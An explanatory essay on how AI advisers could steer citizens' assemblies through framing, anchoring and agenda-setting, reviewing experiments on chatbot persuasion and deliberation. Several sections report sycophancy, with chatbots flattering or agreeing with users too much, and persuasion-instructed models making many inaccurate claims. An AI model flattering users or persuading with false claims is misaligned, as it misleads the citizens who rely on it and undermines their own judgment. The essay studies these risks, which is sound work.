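# How AI advisers could frame the choices of citizens' assemblies and juries

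## What citizens' assemblies and juries do, and where an AI adviser enters

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually drawn by lot, who learn about a public question, discuss it and advise a government on it. It is one kind of lay deliberative body. Others include deliberative polls, citizens' juries and court juries. Governments have consulted such bodies on issues including abortion, urban planning and climate policy. The *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that promotes assemblies, counts 733 of these processes between 1986 and October 2023. A 2026 DemocracyNext paper, *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, puts the total above 1,000.

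Organizers have begun to try AI systems in these bodies. An AI adviser is a system that members consult for information, arguments, options or wording. An AI mediator turns members' separate opinions into statements meant to win the group's support. The worry about both is that the system, or whoever set it up, will steer people who are supposed to make up their own minds. How serious that worry is depends a good deal on the stage at which the system is used.

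### From the question to the vote

Every assembly has a commissioner, the authority that sets it up and gives it a question. A team of organizers recruits members, prepares briefing materials, invites experts and supplies facilitators to guide the discussion.

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate shows the whole process on an unusually large scale. It ran for nine months in 2019 and 2020 and cost €6.7 million. In *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) report what some thirty social scientists observed there. The French government commissioned the convention while looking for a way to end the Yellow Vest protests, which a planned carbon tax increase had helped to set off. The Prime Minister set the question in a letter: how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice".

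Selection by lot usually takes two draws. In the Australian practice described in newDemocracy's *What is a Citizens' Jury?*, people who are invited register if they are available, and the organizers then draw again from those who registered to match the population's make-up. The organizers of the French climate convention generated 300,000 telephone numbers, reached 11,400 people and selected 190 to fill quotas for age, gender, education, region and type of job. In the end, 159 counted as members. They cared more about the environment than the public did, as one would expect of volunteers, but their views on general political matters matched the public's fairly well.

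In the learning phase, members hear and question experts and advocates. The French members began with climate scientists, then split at random into five groups (housing, work, transport, food, consumption) that alternated hearings with round-table discussion. Drafting went on at the same time. Between sessions, facilitators compiled the members' ideas, technical advisers assessed them, and legal advisers rewrote them in legal terms. The members began each new session from the reworked text. At the end they voted on 44 blocks of measures and passed all but one. President Macron promised to support 146 of the 149 approved measures. The members met again in February 2021 and graded the government's follow-up at about three out of ten.

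Most assemblies are shorter and cheaper. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Citizens’ Assemblies* (McKinney, 2024) describes a typical assembly as having 99 to 150 members and lasting several weekends. It divides the process into recruitment and planning, learning, deliberation, decision-making and follow-up.

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, small-group discussion and time with experts, and then survey them again. The result is the change in their answers, and participants don't have to draft or agree on a text. A citizens' jury is more like a small citizens' assembly, typically with 12 to 25 people meeting over a few days. A trial jury decides a case instead of advising on policy, and legal rules bar jurors from seeking information outside the courtroom, including from AI.

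### Four terms and a traffic budget

Suppose a city council asks an assembly of 100 residents how to divide its traffic budget among roads, buses, cycling and pedestrian safety. The City of Melbourne did something similar when it put its ten-year financial plan to a People's Panel. VLGA's *Citizen Juries*, an overview for local governments, puts the panel's cost at about $180,000.

Framing means presenting a question so that some considerations stand out more than others. For example, a member might ask the AI adviser what the budget is really about. An accurate answer could start with minutes lost in traffic jams, which makes wider roads look like the natural remedy, or with injuries at crossings, which makes wider roads look like part of the problem.

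Anchoring is the influence of a first number, option or wording on later judgments. If an AI adviser mentions that a city like theirs might spend 10% on cycling, assembly members might settle on 12%, whereas the same members might have settled on 25% if it had mentioned 30%. Trial lawyers know the effect well. The Jury Expert, a journal about jury trials, describes how jurors start their negotiations over money from a particular sum, most often one that an attorney has suggested.

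Homogenization is a drop in the variety of opinions, reasons or wording. It can happen within one group, when members who wanted better buses for different reasons all write "equitable access to mobility". It can also happen across groups, when assemblies in thirty cities consult the same model and produce the same five options. No single assembly could notice the second form, because each would see only its own discussion.

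Agenda-setting power is control over which questions and options a body considers, and in what order. Say residents send in 400 suggestions and an AI system sorts them into six options. If the system puts a congestion charge under "other revenue", the assembly never votes on the charge. Several parties share this power. The developer trains the underlying model, and the organizers, or a company they hire, write the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user writes to it. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that private firms without a democratic mandate now decide which voices these tools surface and how they frame trade-offs, and that the public bodies buying the tools mostly lack the staff to check them.

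### Where AI could come in

McKinney lists eleven possible uses of AI and matches them to the phases of an assembly. The right-hand column applies them to the traffic budget.

| Phase | Possible uses | In the traffic-budget assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and planning | Clustering public input to help set the agenda | Sorting residents' complaints into themes before the first meeting |
| Learning | Simplifying and summarizing materials; helping members think of questions for experts; answering members' questions | A chatbot that explains what a bus lane costs and what it does to car traffic |
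| Deliberation and decision | Facilitating; measuring the quality of discussion; playing devil's advocate; combining the results of many groups; writing consensus statements | Turning the notes of ten tables into one draft division of the money |
| Follow-up | Communicating the results to the public | Separate versions of the report for drivers and for parents |
| All phases | Translation | Letting residents follow the discussion in their own language |

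The list covers possible uses, which McKinney drew from the literature, interviews with four practitioners and the experience of one global climate assembly. The uses differ in how close they come to the members' own judgment. An AI that writes consensus statements makes proposals, while one that translates does not, even if it translates poorly. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, has already written such statements in experiments. One of the practitioners, Kelly McBride, who co-led the design of Scotland's Climate Assembly, asked of that use, "at what point does the AI become a participant?" McKinney singles out a more modest use, the chatbot that answers members' questions, as especially high-risk, because a biased or invented answer becomes part of what members take to be the facts.

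Political scientists and computer scientists at the University of Wuppertal built such a chatbot for an assembly on democratic participation in a mid-sized German municipality. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes the assembly as the first in Germany where members could use a purpose-built AI system. The team filled the chatbot's database with the information the invited experts had provided, and members could query it whenever they liked. In Finland, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues tested ways of using generative AI to help members draft a written statement, which involves summarizing, ranking and editing arguments. *Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools* describes their pilot, the Citizens' Assembly on Energy Consumption, held in winter 2025.

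The French company Make.org built a tool called Panoramic so that, after the convention on the end of life had met, anyone could ask what its 185 members had heard and said. The system searches the convention's records for 30 to 50 relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who sat on the convention's governance committee, complained in an interview with Democracy Technologies that the tool mostly repeated the experts. This happened because cameras had filmed the plenary sessions, where experts spoke, but apparently not the small groups, where members talked to each other. Such a system can report its sources faithfully and still give a lopsided picture, because its answers depend on what people chose to record.

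The more ambitious items, such as an AI devil's advocate or a live meter of discussion quality, are still proposals in McKinney's account. DemocracyNext suggests judging tools in advance by what they take away from members. Automated transcription and scheduling take away almost nothing that members would have learned from doing. An AI that drafts a first summary or filters a list of questions does some of the members' work, but they can still critique the result. If AI does the group's sense-making, little deliberation remains. The paper admits that this is reasoning from first principles, since few of the tools have been tested to see whether people keep their abilities once the tool is gone.

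### How much organizers and experts already steer

Assemblies are steered even without AI, because someone writes the briefing book and someone chooses the speakers. Walker (2018) presents a plan to limit this steering, from the newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian group that works with governments on citizens' juries. A government agency would write the book, government and opposition could both challenge it, and the organizers would then ask jurors what they still need to know and whom they trust to inform them.

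The French convention was less open about such choices. A governance committee, set up at the Prime Minister's request, ran the agenda and invited the experts, mostly at its own discretion. Giraudet and colleagues found that it did not always make its criteria explicit and that several requests from members for particular speakers went unfulfilled. Experts on the same topic typically spoke in turn, without a chance to challenge each other's evidence. Some technical advisers promoted certain measures or dismissed others. The committee's most important and least visible decision may have been to organize the five groups around energy demand, which left energy supply, including nuclear power, largely undiscussed.

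Members relied on the information they were given. Of the 65 who answered a survey in the last session, 92% named the external experts among the most important sources of their opinions, 74% the technical advisers and 72% the organizers' documentation. Members learned the voting rules only hours before the vote. The researchers judge that voting on whole blocks raised approval, since nobody could reject one measure without rejecting the rest of its block. Most blocks passed with 85% or more.

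Yet the members also overruled the people running the convention. The committee had planned a special group on the carbon tax, and in the first session 72 of 136 respondents favoured raising the tax to limit emissions. During the second session, a few members vehemently interrupted a panel of economists, saying they had not come to make up for the government's failures, and the tax never returned to the agenda. By the final session, 57% of those voting backed waiting five years before discussing any increase. Members also refused to send their technical measures to a referendum, although prominent organizers had encouraged them to.

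Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the steering bodies exerted significant framing effects but left the members' independence intact. The evidence for the framing effects is stronger than the evidence for independence. The carbon tax episode shows that members could remove an item from the agenda, but only a handful of them did so, and about half of those surveyed had supported the policy, which makes it questionable evidence of collective control. Because there was only one convention, we also can't know what the same people would have proposed after hearing other experts. In *Citizen's Climate Convention* (2020), the French think tank Terra Nova defended heavy use of experts, arguing that members would otherwise know too little. The same trade-off applies to an AI adviser. It is fairer to compare an AI adviser with a real assembly, where nobody fully explained how the speakers were selected,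 than with an ideal of unaided citizens.

### When members change their minds

Whoever supplies the information has a great deal of influence if people change their opinions mainly while learning, and less if they change them in discussion. The classic evidence comes from a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, Australia, on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through rainforest. *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) describes how twelve residents spent a day on briefing and a site visit, two days hearing and questioning witnesses, and a fourth day discussing the evidence and writing their report. They filled in a survey at the start, after the last witness and at the end, and ranked five options ranging from paving the road to closing it.

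At the start, seven of the twelve jurors ranked closure last and two ranked it first. At the end, seven ranked it first and nobody ranked it last. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, used the middle survey to date the change, and found that jurors' attitudes had moved much more in the information phase than in the formal discussion. They attribute this to "deliberation within", in which people argue a question through in their own heads once they have a reason to, such as expecting to defend a view before others.

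An obvious objection is that the information phase came first and lasted three times as long. Goodin and Niemeyer reply that the changes were neither steady nor in proportion to the time spent. But twelve people is a small sample, and the phases were not fully separate, since jurors talked among themselves while preparing questions for witnesses. Niemeyer and Blamey also describe an event that makes the role of facts less clear. The bus fell behind schedule and had to turn round on the steepest stretch of the track. Standing there, between the forest and the fresh concrete, seems to have set several jurors thinking, although one of them reported learning little that was new.

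Later work mostly agrees about the timing. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, ran three Scottish juries on wind farms, with 47 people in all, and surveyed them four times. On a scale of support for wind power from −12 to 12, the average fell by 3.11 points during the information phase, by 0.02 in the two or three weeks between meetings and by 0.81 during deliberation. The paper also cites Canadian assemblies where information had the most influence even though discussion took place both before and after the information session, which partly answers the objection about order. An Irish experiment from 2011 gives more weight to meeting. People who received the same information packs but never met changed their opinions less than those who did. This is consistent with Goodin and Niemeyer's argument about anticipation,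 but it also means that reading alone does not produce the full change.

A balanced list of sources can still move a group's opinion a long way, and how far depends on who takes part. Jurors in Scotland heard one witness who aimed at an impartial overview, then speakers for and against wind power, then speakers for and against wind farms. Opinion still moved mostly towards opposition. In Helensburgh, where developers were proposing a wind farm nearby, the average dropped by 7 points in a day, compared with about 1 point in Aberfeldy, which already had a wind farm.

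An AI adviser that answers questions would be used mostly in this phase. The Scottish jurors agreed on their questions in small groups and put them to the witnesses in front of everybody, but a member using a chatbot may get an answer alone, with no opposing speaker to dispute it and no other member hearing it. Weinberg notes that if the system also adapts its material to each user, people in the same discussion may be working from different sets of facts.

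An AI adviser could, however, remain available after human experts go home. McKinney reports that members of the global climate assembly could not properly scrutinize the evidence because the witnesses were often not there to answer. An adviser with access to sources beyond the organizers' list could even reduce the organizers' control, by giving members the second opinion that French assembly members asked for and did not always get. The Wuppertal chatbot lacks that advantage because it uses only the invited experts' material, but this allows tighter control over its sources.

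### The three fears as testable claims

The jury studies show when opinions are most likely to change. They involved no AI, so they don't show whether an AI system's answers sway people as witnesses do. To find out, researchers would have to restate each fear as a testable claim.

**Members' views grow alike.** The claim is that members who consult an AI adviser end up with less varied opinions, reasons or wording than similar members who get comparable information from human experts. A before-and-after survey cannot test this, because views can converge without AI, as the Queensland jurors' rankings did. The claim would be weaker if the two sets of members ended up equally varied, or if twenty assemblies that shared one model differed from each other as much as twenty that used none.

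**Members anchor on the model's formulation.** This is the claim that the AI system's first figure, option or draft pulls the final decision towards itself. To test it, an experimenter could have the adviser mention a 10% share for cycling to some randomly chosen groups and a 30% share to the others. If both sets of groups settle on about the same share, or if an initial gap closes during discussion, the claim is wrong for decisions of that sort.

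**Agenda-setting power passes to those who build or configure the model.** If this claim is right, two models, or one model under two system prompts, would turn the same public input into different lists of options, and the assembly's recommendations would follow the list it received. Evidence against the claim would be lists that stay the same across models and prompts, or members who restore a congestion charge missing from their list as readily as the French members struck out the carbon tax.

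## How an AI adviser's answers change members' opinions

Members would ask an AI adviser most of their questions in the learning phase, when the Queensland and Scottish jurors changed their minds most. Since 2024, several research teams have measured how talking to a chatbot affects people's opinions on policy. Nearly all recruited paid participants online, who talked to the chatbot alone and never met each other. The experiments therefore cover only the part of an assembly in which a single member questions the AI.

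### One question and its answer

Suppose a member of the traffic-budget assembly drives to work and asks the adviser, "Will more bike lanes make traffic worse?" The organizers have told the adviser to stay neutral, and everything in its answer is true.

1. The question sets the standard. Because it asks about traffic, an answer that keeps to it will judge bike lanes by what they do to cars. A question about how children get to school would have brought out other facts.
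2. The model selects considerations. Road capacity, short car trips, crashes, shop takings, building costs and winter maintenance all bear on the question, and a reply of 200 or 300 words has room for perhaps four of them.
3. The other considerations drop out. The member has no way of seeing from the reply that maintenance is missing.
4. The reply has an order and a tone. It might open with a study in which car journeys took no longer and close with "some drivers have raised concerns". The same material in reverse order, with the drivers' side under "findings", would leave a different impression.
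5. The member follows up. The next question usually grows out of the last answer, and chatbots often suggest one, such as how other cities replaced lost parking. If the member accepts, the conversation is now about parking.
6. The member's view changes. In the morning the member would have given cycling 10% of the budget. Now it is 15%, and the member can give reasons for it.

Each of the first five steps involves framing, although nobody here is trying to persuade the member. A human expert also has to choose what to mention and what to put first, but an opposing speaker can then choose differently.

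Some of an AI adviser's omissions follow a pattern. In *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, Mowbray describes asking ChatGPT to write briefings for an imagined assembly on assisted dying. The briefings summarized the ethical and legal questions well but contained no case studies or personal testimony, which members tend to rely on when they talk to each other. This was an informal test of one older model. An organizer could ask the AI for testimony, but a member who doesn't know it is missing probably wouldn't.

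### What members think to ask

An experiment on town planning showed how much an AI adviser's effect on members' opinions depends on the questions they ask. In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to imagine they lived in a fictional city and to vote on a street redesign that added bike lanes and greenery and removed parking. The researchers modelled the briefing on real planning documents from Lausanne, Switzerland. Like those documents, it left out the project's cost and construction time.

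After the briefing, participants could talk to two chatbots, both running on GPT-4o. "Flo" answered factual questions and "Gustavo" encouraged reflection. People in pilot runs had asked about money and time, so the researchers gave both chatbots information about the project's cost and duration. In the experiment, 36% of participants asked Flo what the project would cost and 15% asked how long it would take, and only those who asked received the answers.

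It is unknown whether the cost would have changed anyone's vote, because about 96% approved the redesign, which left little room for differences. Still, an assembly would have the problem that Weinberg sees in personalized material, with members discussing the same question from different facts. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that cities use such trials to find gaps in a briefing before publishing it. For example, a briefing should include the cost if a third of readers have to ask about it.

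The chatbots also met a demand for information, because no briefing book could anticipate all of the participants' questions. Even on topics the briefing covered, three quarters of the questions went beyond what it contained. One participant wanted to know whether the new trees were well rooted, since urban trees often fail when they aren't.

The format of the briefing may also have affected what participants asked. Half of them read text with pictures, and the other half got the same facts in a narrated 360-degree video. Of the topics readers raised with Flo, 55% were outside the briefing, compared with 46% for viewers. This difference is only suggestive, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time if the format made no difference (p = 0.07). If the effect is real, organizers can influence what members ask an AI adviser through the format of the briefing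 they give beforehand.

### Conversations without an instruction to persuade

The most direct test of ordinary, uninstructed answers, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), compares them with deliberative polls. It uses 65 policy proposals from four American polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran between 2019 and 2023. The proposals concerned taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and how AI chatbots should behave. For each proposal, the polls recorded how average opinion changed between the first and last surveys.

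The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans, asked for their views on some of the same proposals, had them chat with an AI model and asked again. About three quarters discussed the policy topic, while the rest, a control group, chatted about travel. Each participant talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. In the policy conversations, the system prompt only instructed the model not to disclose its name or maker. Participants were given a ready-made first message, which they could edit, asking the chatbot to be a discussion partner. They sent 6.6 messages on average and spent about ten minutes.

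Opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. The correlation was statistically significant for the proposals on both American politics (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01), and the control group showed no sign of it. So the match came from discussing the topic, not from simply talking to a chatbot or answering the questions a second time.

The size of the movement is harder to judge. About 44% of those who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. These averages count movement in either direction as positive, so they include noise. Someone who marks 6 and then 7 ten minutes later may not have changed their mind. If one person moves from 5 to 6 and another from 5 to 4, the average movement is a full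 point, although the group's average opinion is the same. The travel group's answers also drifted, so only movement beyond theirs counts as an effect of the policy conversation. This effect was still statistically significant, but Hewitt and colleagues describe it as modest compared with experiments in which researchers told the models to persuade.

The six models barely differed in their effect on participants' opinions. The differences looked significant on one of the twelve topics, emissions targets, but not after the researchers corrected for the number of topics tested. This similarity fits earlier findings that political biases correlate across models. Participants rated DeepSeek's answers as accurate, compelling and enjoyable and gave GPT-5 lower marks on most counts, yet the two changed opinions by about the same amount. Organizers who pick an adviser by asking members how they liked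 it would therefore learn little about its influence.

### Why the spread of opinion did not fall

Deliberative polls often bring people's opinions closer together. In the original polls, the standard deviation of answers, roughly the typical distance from the average, fell by 0.13. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed (+0.03) after the chatbot conversations.

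The rise was significant against the same people's earlier answers (p < 0.01) but not against the change in the control group (p = 0.07). The comparison with the control group matters more, because people's answers may spread out a little the second time they take a survey, whatever they talked about in between. The control group was only a quarter of the sample, so the estimate of its change is imprecise. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that the chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together the way the polls had, and weaker evidence that they pushed opinions further apart.

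Hewitt and colleagues suggest that one possible cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a supporter and an opponent of a wealth tax both get encouraging replies, both may become more certain of their views. Hewitt and colleagues did not test this, but other work makes it plausible. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbot design, cites findings that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more than other people do, and that users trust them more for it. In the town-planning experiment, eight of the 200 participants complained unprompted that the chatbots agreed with them or flattered them too much.

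*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a small experiment with 83 people. In it, 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that supported them. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

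A simpler explanation than flattery is that someone who chats with a model for ten minutes doesn't meet anyone who votes differently. Participants in a deliberative poll sit at a table with such people and have to listen to them. Even a model that never flattered anyone might therefore fail to narrow the gap between the parties. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare a default model with one instructed to challenge users, while keeping everybody alone. If sycophancy is the cause, the second model should reduce the spread.

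### What a match with deliberative polls can prove

Hewitt and colleagues take the correlation with the polls as evidence that the models' influence is broadly desirable. They argue that people who disagree about taxes can still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change minds. If chatbots move opinion in the same direction as these polls, that counts in the chatbots' favour, though other evidence could still count against them.

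If an AI adviser changes people's opinions in the same way as a deliberative poll, that doesn't show that it helped them deliberate. A leaflet urging readers towards a past poll's conclusions could produce the same changes. A deliberative poll is fair because participants hear opposing experts, question them and answer to each other, and comparing average opinions before and after doesn't measure any of this. The results could also match because the experts who write briefing materials and the texts used to train AI models may lean the same way on some issues.

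Hewitt and colleagues concede much of this. They note that people choose what goes into the briefing materials, that models may change beliefs by quite different routes, and that a model could sometimes inform people better than a poll did. They also advise against using the benchmark as a training target. It works best for detecting problems. If the models had moved opinion in the opposite direction from the polls, an organizer would have had good reason to worry. Passing the test removes that worry but doesn't establish that the process was sound.

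### When the model has instructions to persuade

An organizer, or a company working for one, could write a system prompt designed to sway members. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such instructions can change people's opinions. The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, instructing 19 language models to move people towards an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from small open ones, such as versions of Qwen and Llama, to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

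The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved average agreement by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5, Grok 3 by 9.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 8.6. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. That difference had a larger effect than a tenfold increase in computing power, which the researchers estimate adds only 1.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

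The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the user's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of such claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between conditions.

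Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. The newer GPT-4o was less accurate when the researchers told it to use information. It then made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Apparently, a model that has to find 25 supporting facts in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

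This is a problem for anyone who designs an AI adviser, because an organizer who asks for thorough answers with plenty of evidence is writing something close to the most persuasive prompt in the experiment. The models in the experiment argued for one side, though, and a thorough answer that covers both sides may not push members either way. But if the selection of material favors one side, as at step 2 of the bike-lane exchange, a longer answer would presumably favor it more strongly.

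### Compared with human experts

Assembly members already hear from skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The humans included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

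The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching helped the debaters a little, but not enough to close the gap. None of the 275 people in the first two studies did better than the average AI. The models' advantage came largely from writing more. A debater took about 95 seconds to type 54 words, whereas the models replied almost at once with nearly 300. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

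That explanation limits how far the findings apply to assemblies. An expert giving a twenty-minute talk isn't slowed by typing and can make many claims. The participants also didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and had no reputation, face or voice to go by. An AI adviser might have a smaller advantage over a good witness in the room, or none, but nobody has tested this.

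Two other results are easier to apply to assemblies. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought the other side had made things up. In a private chat, nobody else is there to catch the error. The effects also faded. After five to ten months, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Fading gives an assembly little protection, because members often vote within days or weeks of hearing the evidence.

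### Between neutral and persuasive

Real advisers will often fall between a bare model and one told to win an argument. Even an adviser that takes no side can move opinion in one direction. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, the model took the position that something did "not go far enough" or that it went "too far", or took no position. All three kinds of conversation shifted opinion relative to a control group. The conversations without a position moved people in the same direction as the "not far enough" conversations, and a bit more than a third as much.

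*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an appeal to values is enough to change a budget decision. In the study, 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots and rated their preferred level of spending on an eight-point scale before and after. One chatbot argued for lower spending and one for higher, both in the language of fiscal responsibility, and the third stayed neutral. The paper names GPT-4 Turbo as the model in one passage and GPT-4o in another.

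Support for spending rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that favoured an increase, but fell by 0.44 with the one that favoured cuts and by 0.25 with the neutral one. Only the chatbot that favoured an increase had a significantly different effect from the neutral one. Wise and colleagues conclude that framing alone can shift a decision. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it can't separate the effect of framing from the effect of instructed persuasion. The prompts for both value-framed chatbots also included an instruction to "persuasively convince the user".

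The paper also reports a backfire effect, in which people moved away from the view of a chatbot whose values clashed with theirs. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that argued for spending cuts, 12 ended up wanting more spending. But so did 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot, so most of the apparent backlash may not come from the clash of values. Among liberals who heard the case for higher spending, the backfire count includes people who argued fiercely but did not change their rating. An organizer should not count on members to resist a slanted adviser just because they disagree with it.

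A cleaner test would give two chatbots the same facts, without telling them to persuade anyone, and have one organize the facts around taxpayers' money and the other around safety.

### What people learn

The evidence is more favourable on whether chatbots leave people better informed. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in the UK researched political issues with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine. Before and after, they rated how much they believed true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two of the four topics, and the other two served as a comparison.

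Researching a topic raised people's belief in true statements and lowered their belief in false ones, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or searched for themselves. The chatbot users took 6% to 10% less time. Both groups also moved towards progressive views on the topics they researched, again by similar amounts. So a shift in opinion after using a chatbot is not by itself evidence that the chatbot is biased.

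In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic. Neither instruction detectably changed what people believed, which seems to contradict the large effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The experiment's design may partly explain the difference. The persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. Participants were also looking up facts, whereas Hackenburg's were discussing an opinion. For the same reasons, the result is only weak evidence that sycophancy doesn't explain the wider spread in DeliberationBench.

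The comparison with a search engine has limits. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary of the research for general readers, points out that a search engine returns a list of different sources, while a chatbot gives a single fluent answer. Chatbot users may therefore know as many facts as search users but have seen fewer points of view. The experiment did not measure how many points of view people saw. Search engines have also started to put AI summaries above their results, so the two tools differ less than they used to.

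An assembly would more likely restrict its adviser to approved sources. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested such a system, BallotBot, which drew on California's official voter guide for the November 2024 referendums. Voters who used the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident than those who used an ordinary digital guide. According to Hausladen and colleagues, the gain in knowledge had disappeared a week later. Most assemblies meet at least a week apart, so members might have to ask the adviser again.

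### Trials in a real assembly

The German assembly on democratic participation, where members could question a chatbot about the experts' material, comes closest to a field test. Blank presented the trial at a political science conference in September 2026. The Wuppertal team observed the whole process, surveyed the members before, during and after it, and interviewed some of them. They wanted to find out how members reacted to the chatbot, how it affected the discussion and whether it added anything of value. The conference abstract gives no results.

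The survey during the process could help show when members' opinions changed, as the middle survey did in Queensland. It would be much harder to attribute those changes to the chatbot. All members could use it, and everything in its database came from experts they had already heard, so a member who changed their mind after a chat might have done so anyway. Those who used it a lot may also have been more interested in the subject from the start. To isolate its effect, organizers would have to give access to a randomly chosen half of the members, or run two assemblies on the same question and provide a chatbot in only one. The first option is cheaper, but members with access would talk to members without it, so the chatbot could influence both groups.

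## How a first suggestion from AI becomes an anchor

Members of an assembly eventually have to write down a decision, such as a sum of money or a recommendation. An AI adviser can suggest either in seconds. Members can change the suggestion, but it may still influence what they decide. This influence is fairly easy to measure for numbers. Wording has no numerical scale, so researchers who study it look at which topics people write about, how much suggested text they accept and what opinions they report afterwards.

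### The pull of a number

The usual measure is the anchoring index, which the psychologists Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995. Researchers mention a high number to one group and a low number to another, ask both the same question and compare the medians, the middle answers of each group:

anchoring index = (median of high-anchor group − median of low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

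Suppose an AI adviser suggests a traffic budget of 20 million to half of an assembly's members and 60 million to the other half. The first half's median answer is 30 million and the second half's is 46 million. The anchoring index is the 16 million gap between the medians divided by the 40 million gap between the suggestions, or 0.4. It would be 0 if the suggestions made no difference and 1 if the medians differed by as much as the suggestions did. Here, each extra million in the suggestion raised the median answer by 400,000 on average.

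The researchers can't tell from the index which anchor had more influence. They would need a third group that received no suggestion. If that group's median were 32 million, most of the effect would come from the high anchor, which would have raised the median answer by 14 million out of a possible 28, while the low anchor would have lowered it by 2 million out of a possible 12.

A high index also doesn't prove that members made a mistake, since advice based on good data from similar cities deserves some weight. The problem in the example is that the two halves received different figures without any justification, and their preferred budgets ended up 16 million apart.

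In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a number influences people differently when it is attributed to an AI rather than a human expert. They asked 273 people to estimate teams' chances of winning matches at the 2024 Olympic Games. For most matches, participants also saw a percentage labelled "AI" or "expert". The researchers had produced these percentages themselves, setting them slightly above or below a realistic value. The high figures were about 15 points above the low ones and led to estimates that were 4.75 points higher, an anchoring index of roughly 0.3 (using averages instead of medians). The AI label had a slightly stronger effect than the expert label, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

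About half of the participants said that neither source had helped them, yet their estimates still moved by 2.7 points.

People also seem to anchor more strongly on a number when they see it before background information than after. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 289 people made eight numerical estimates and saw the anchor either before or after some background information. The paper measured how far the answers were from the anchor, as a share of the distance between the anchor and the true value, so a lower score means stronger anchoring. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when the information came first. An AI adviser would therefore probably anchor members more if they could consult it before the briefing than if they first consulted it afterwards.

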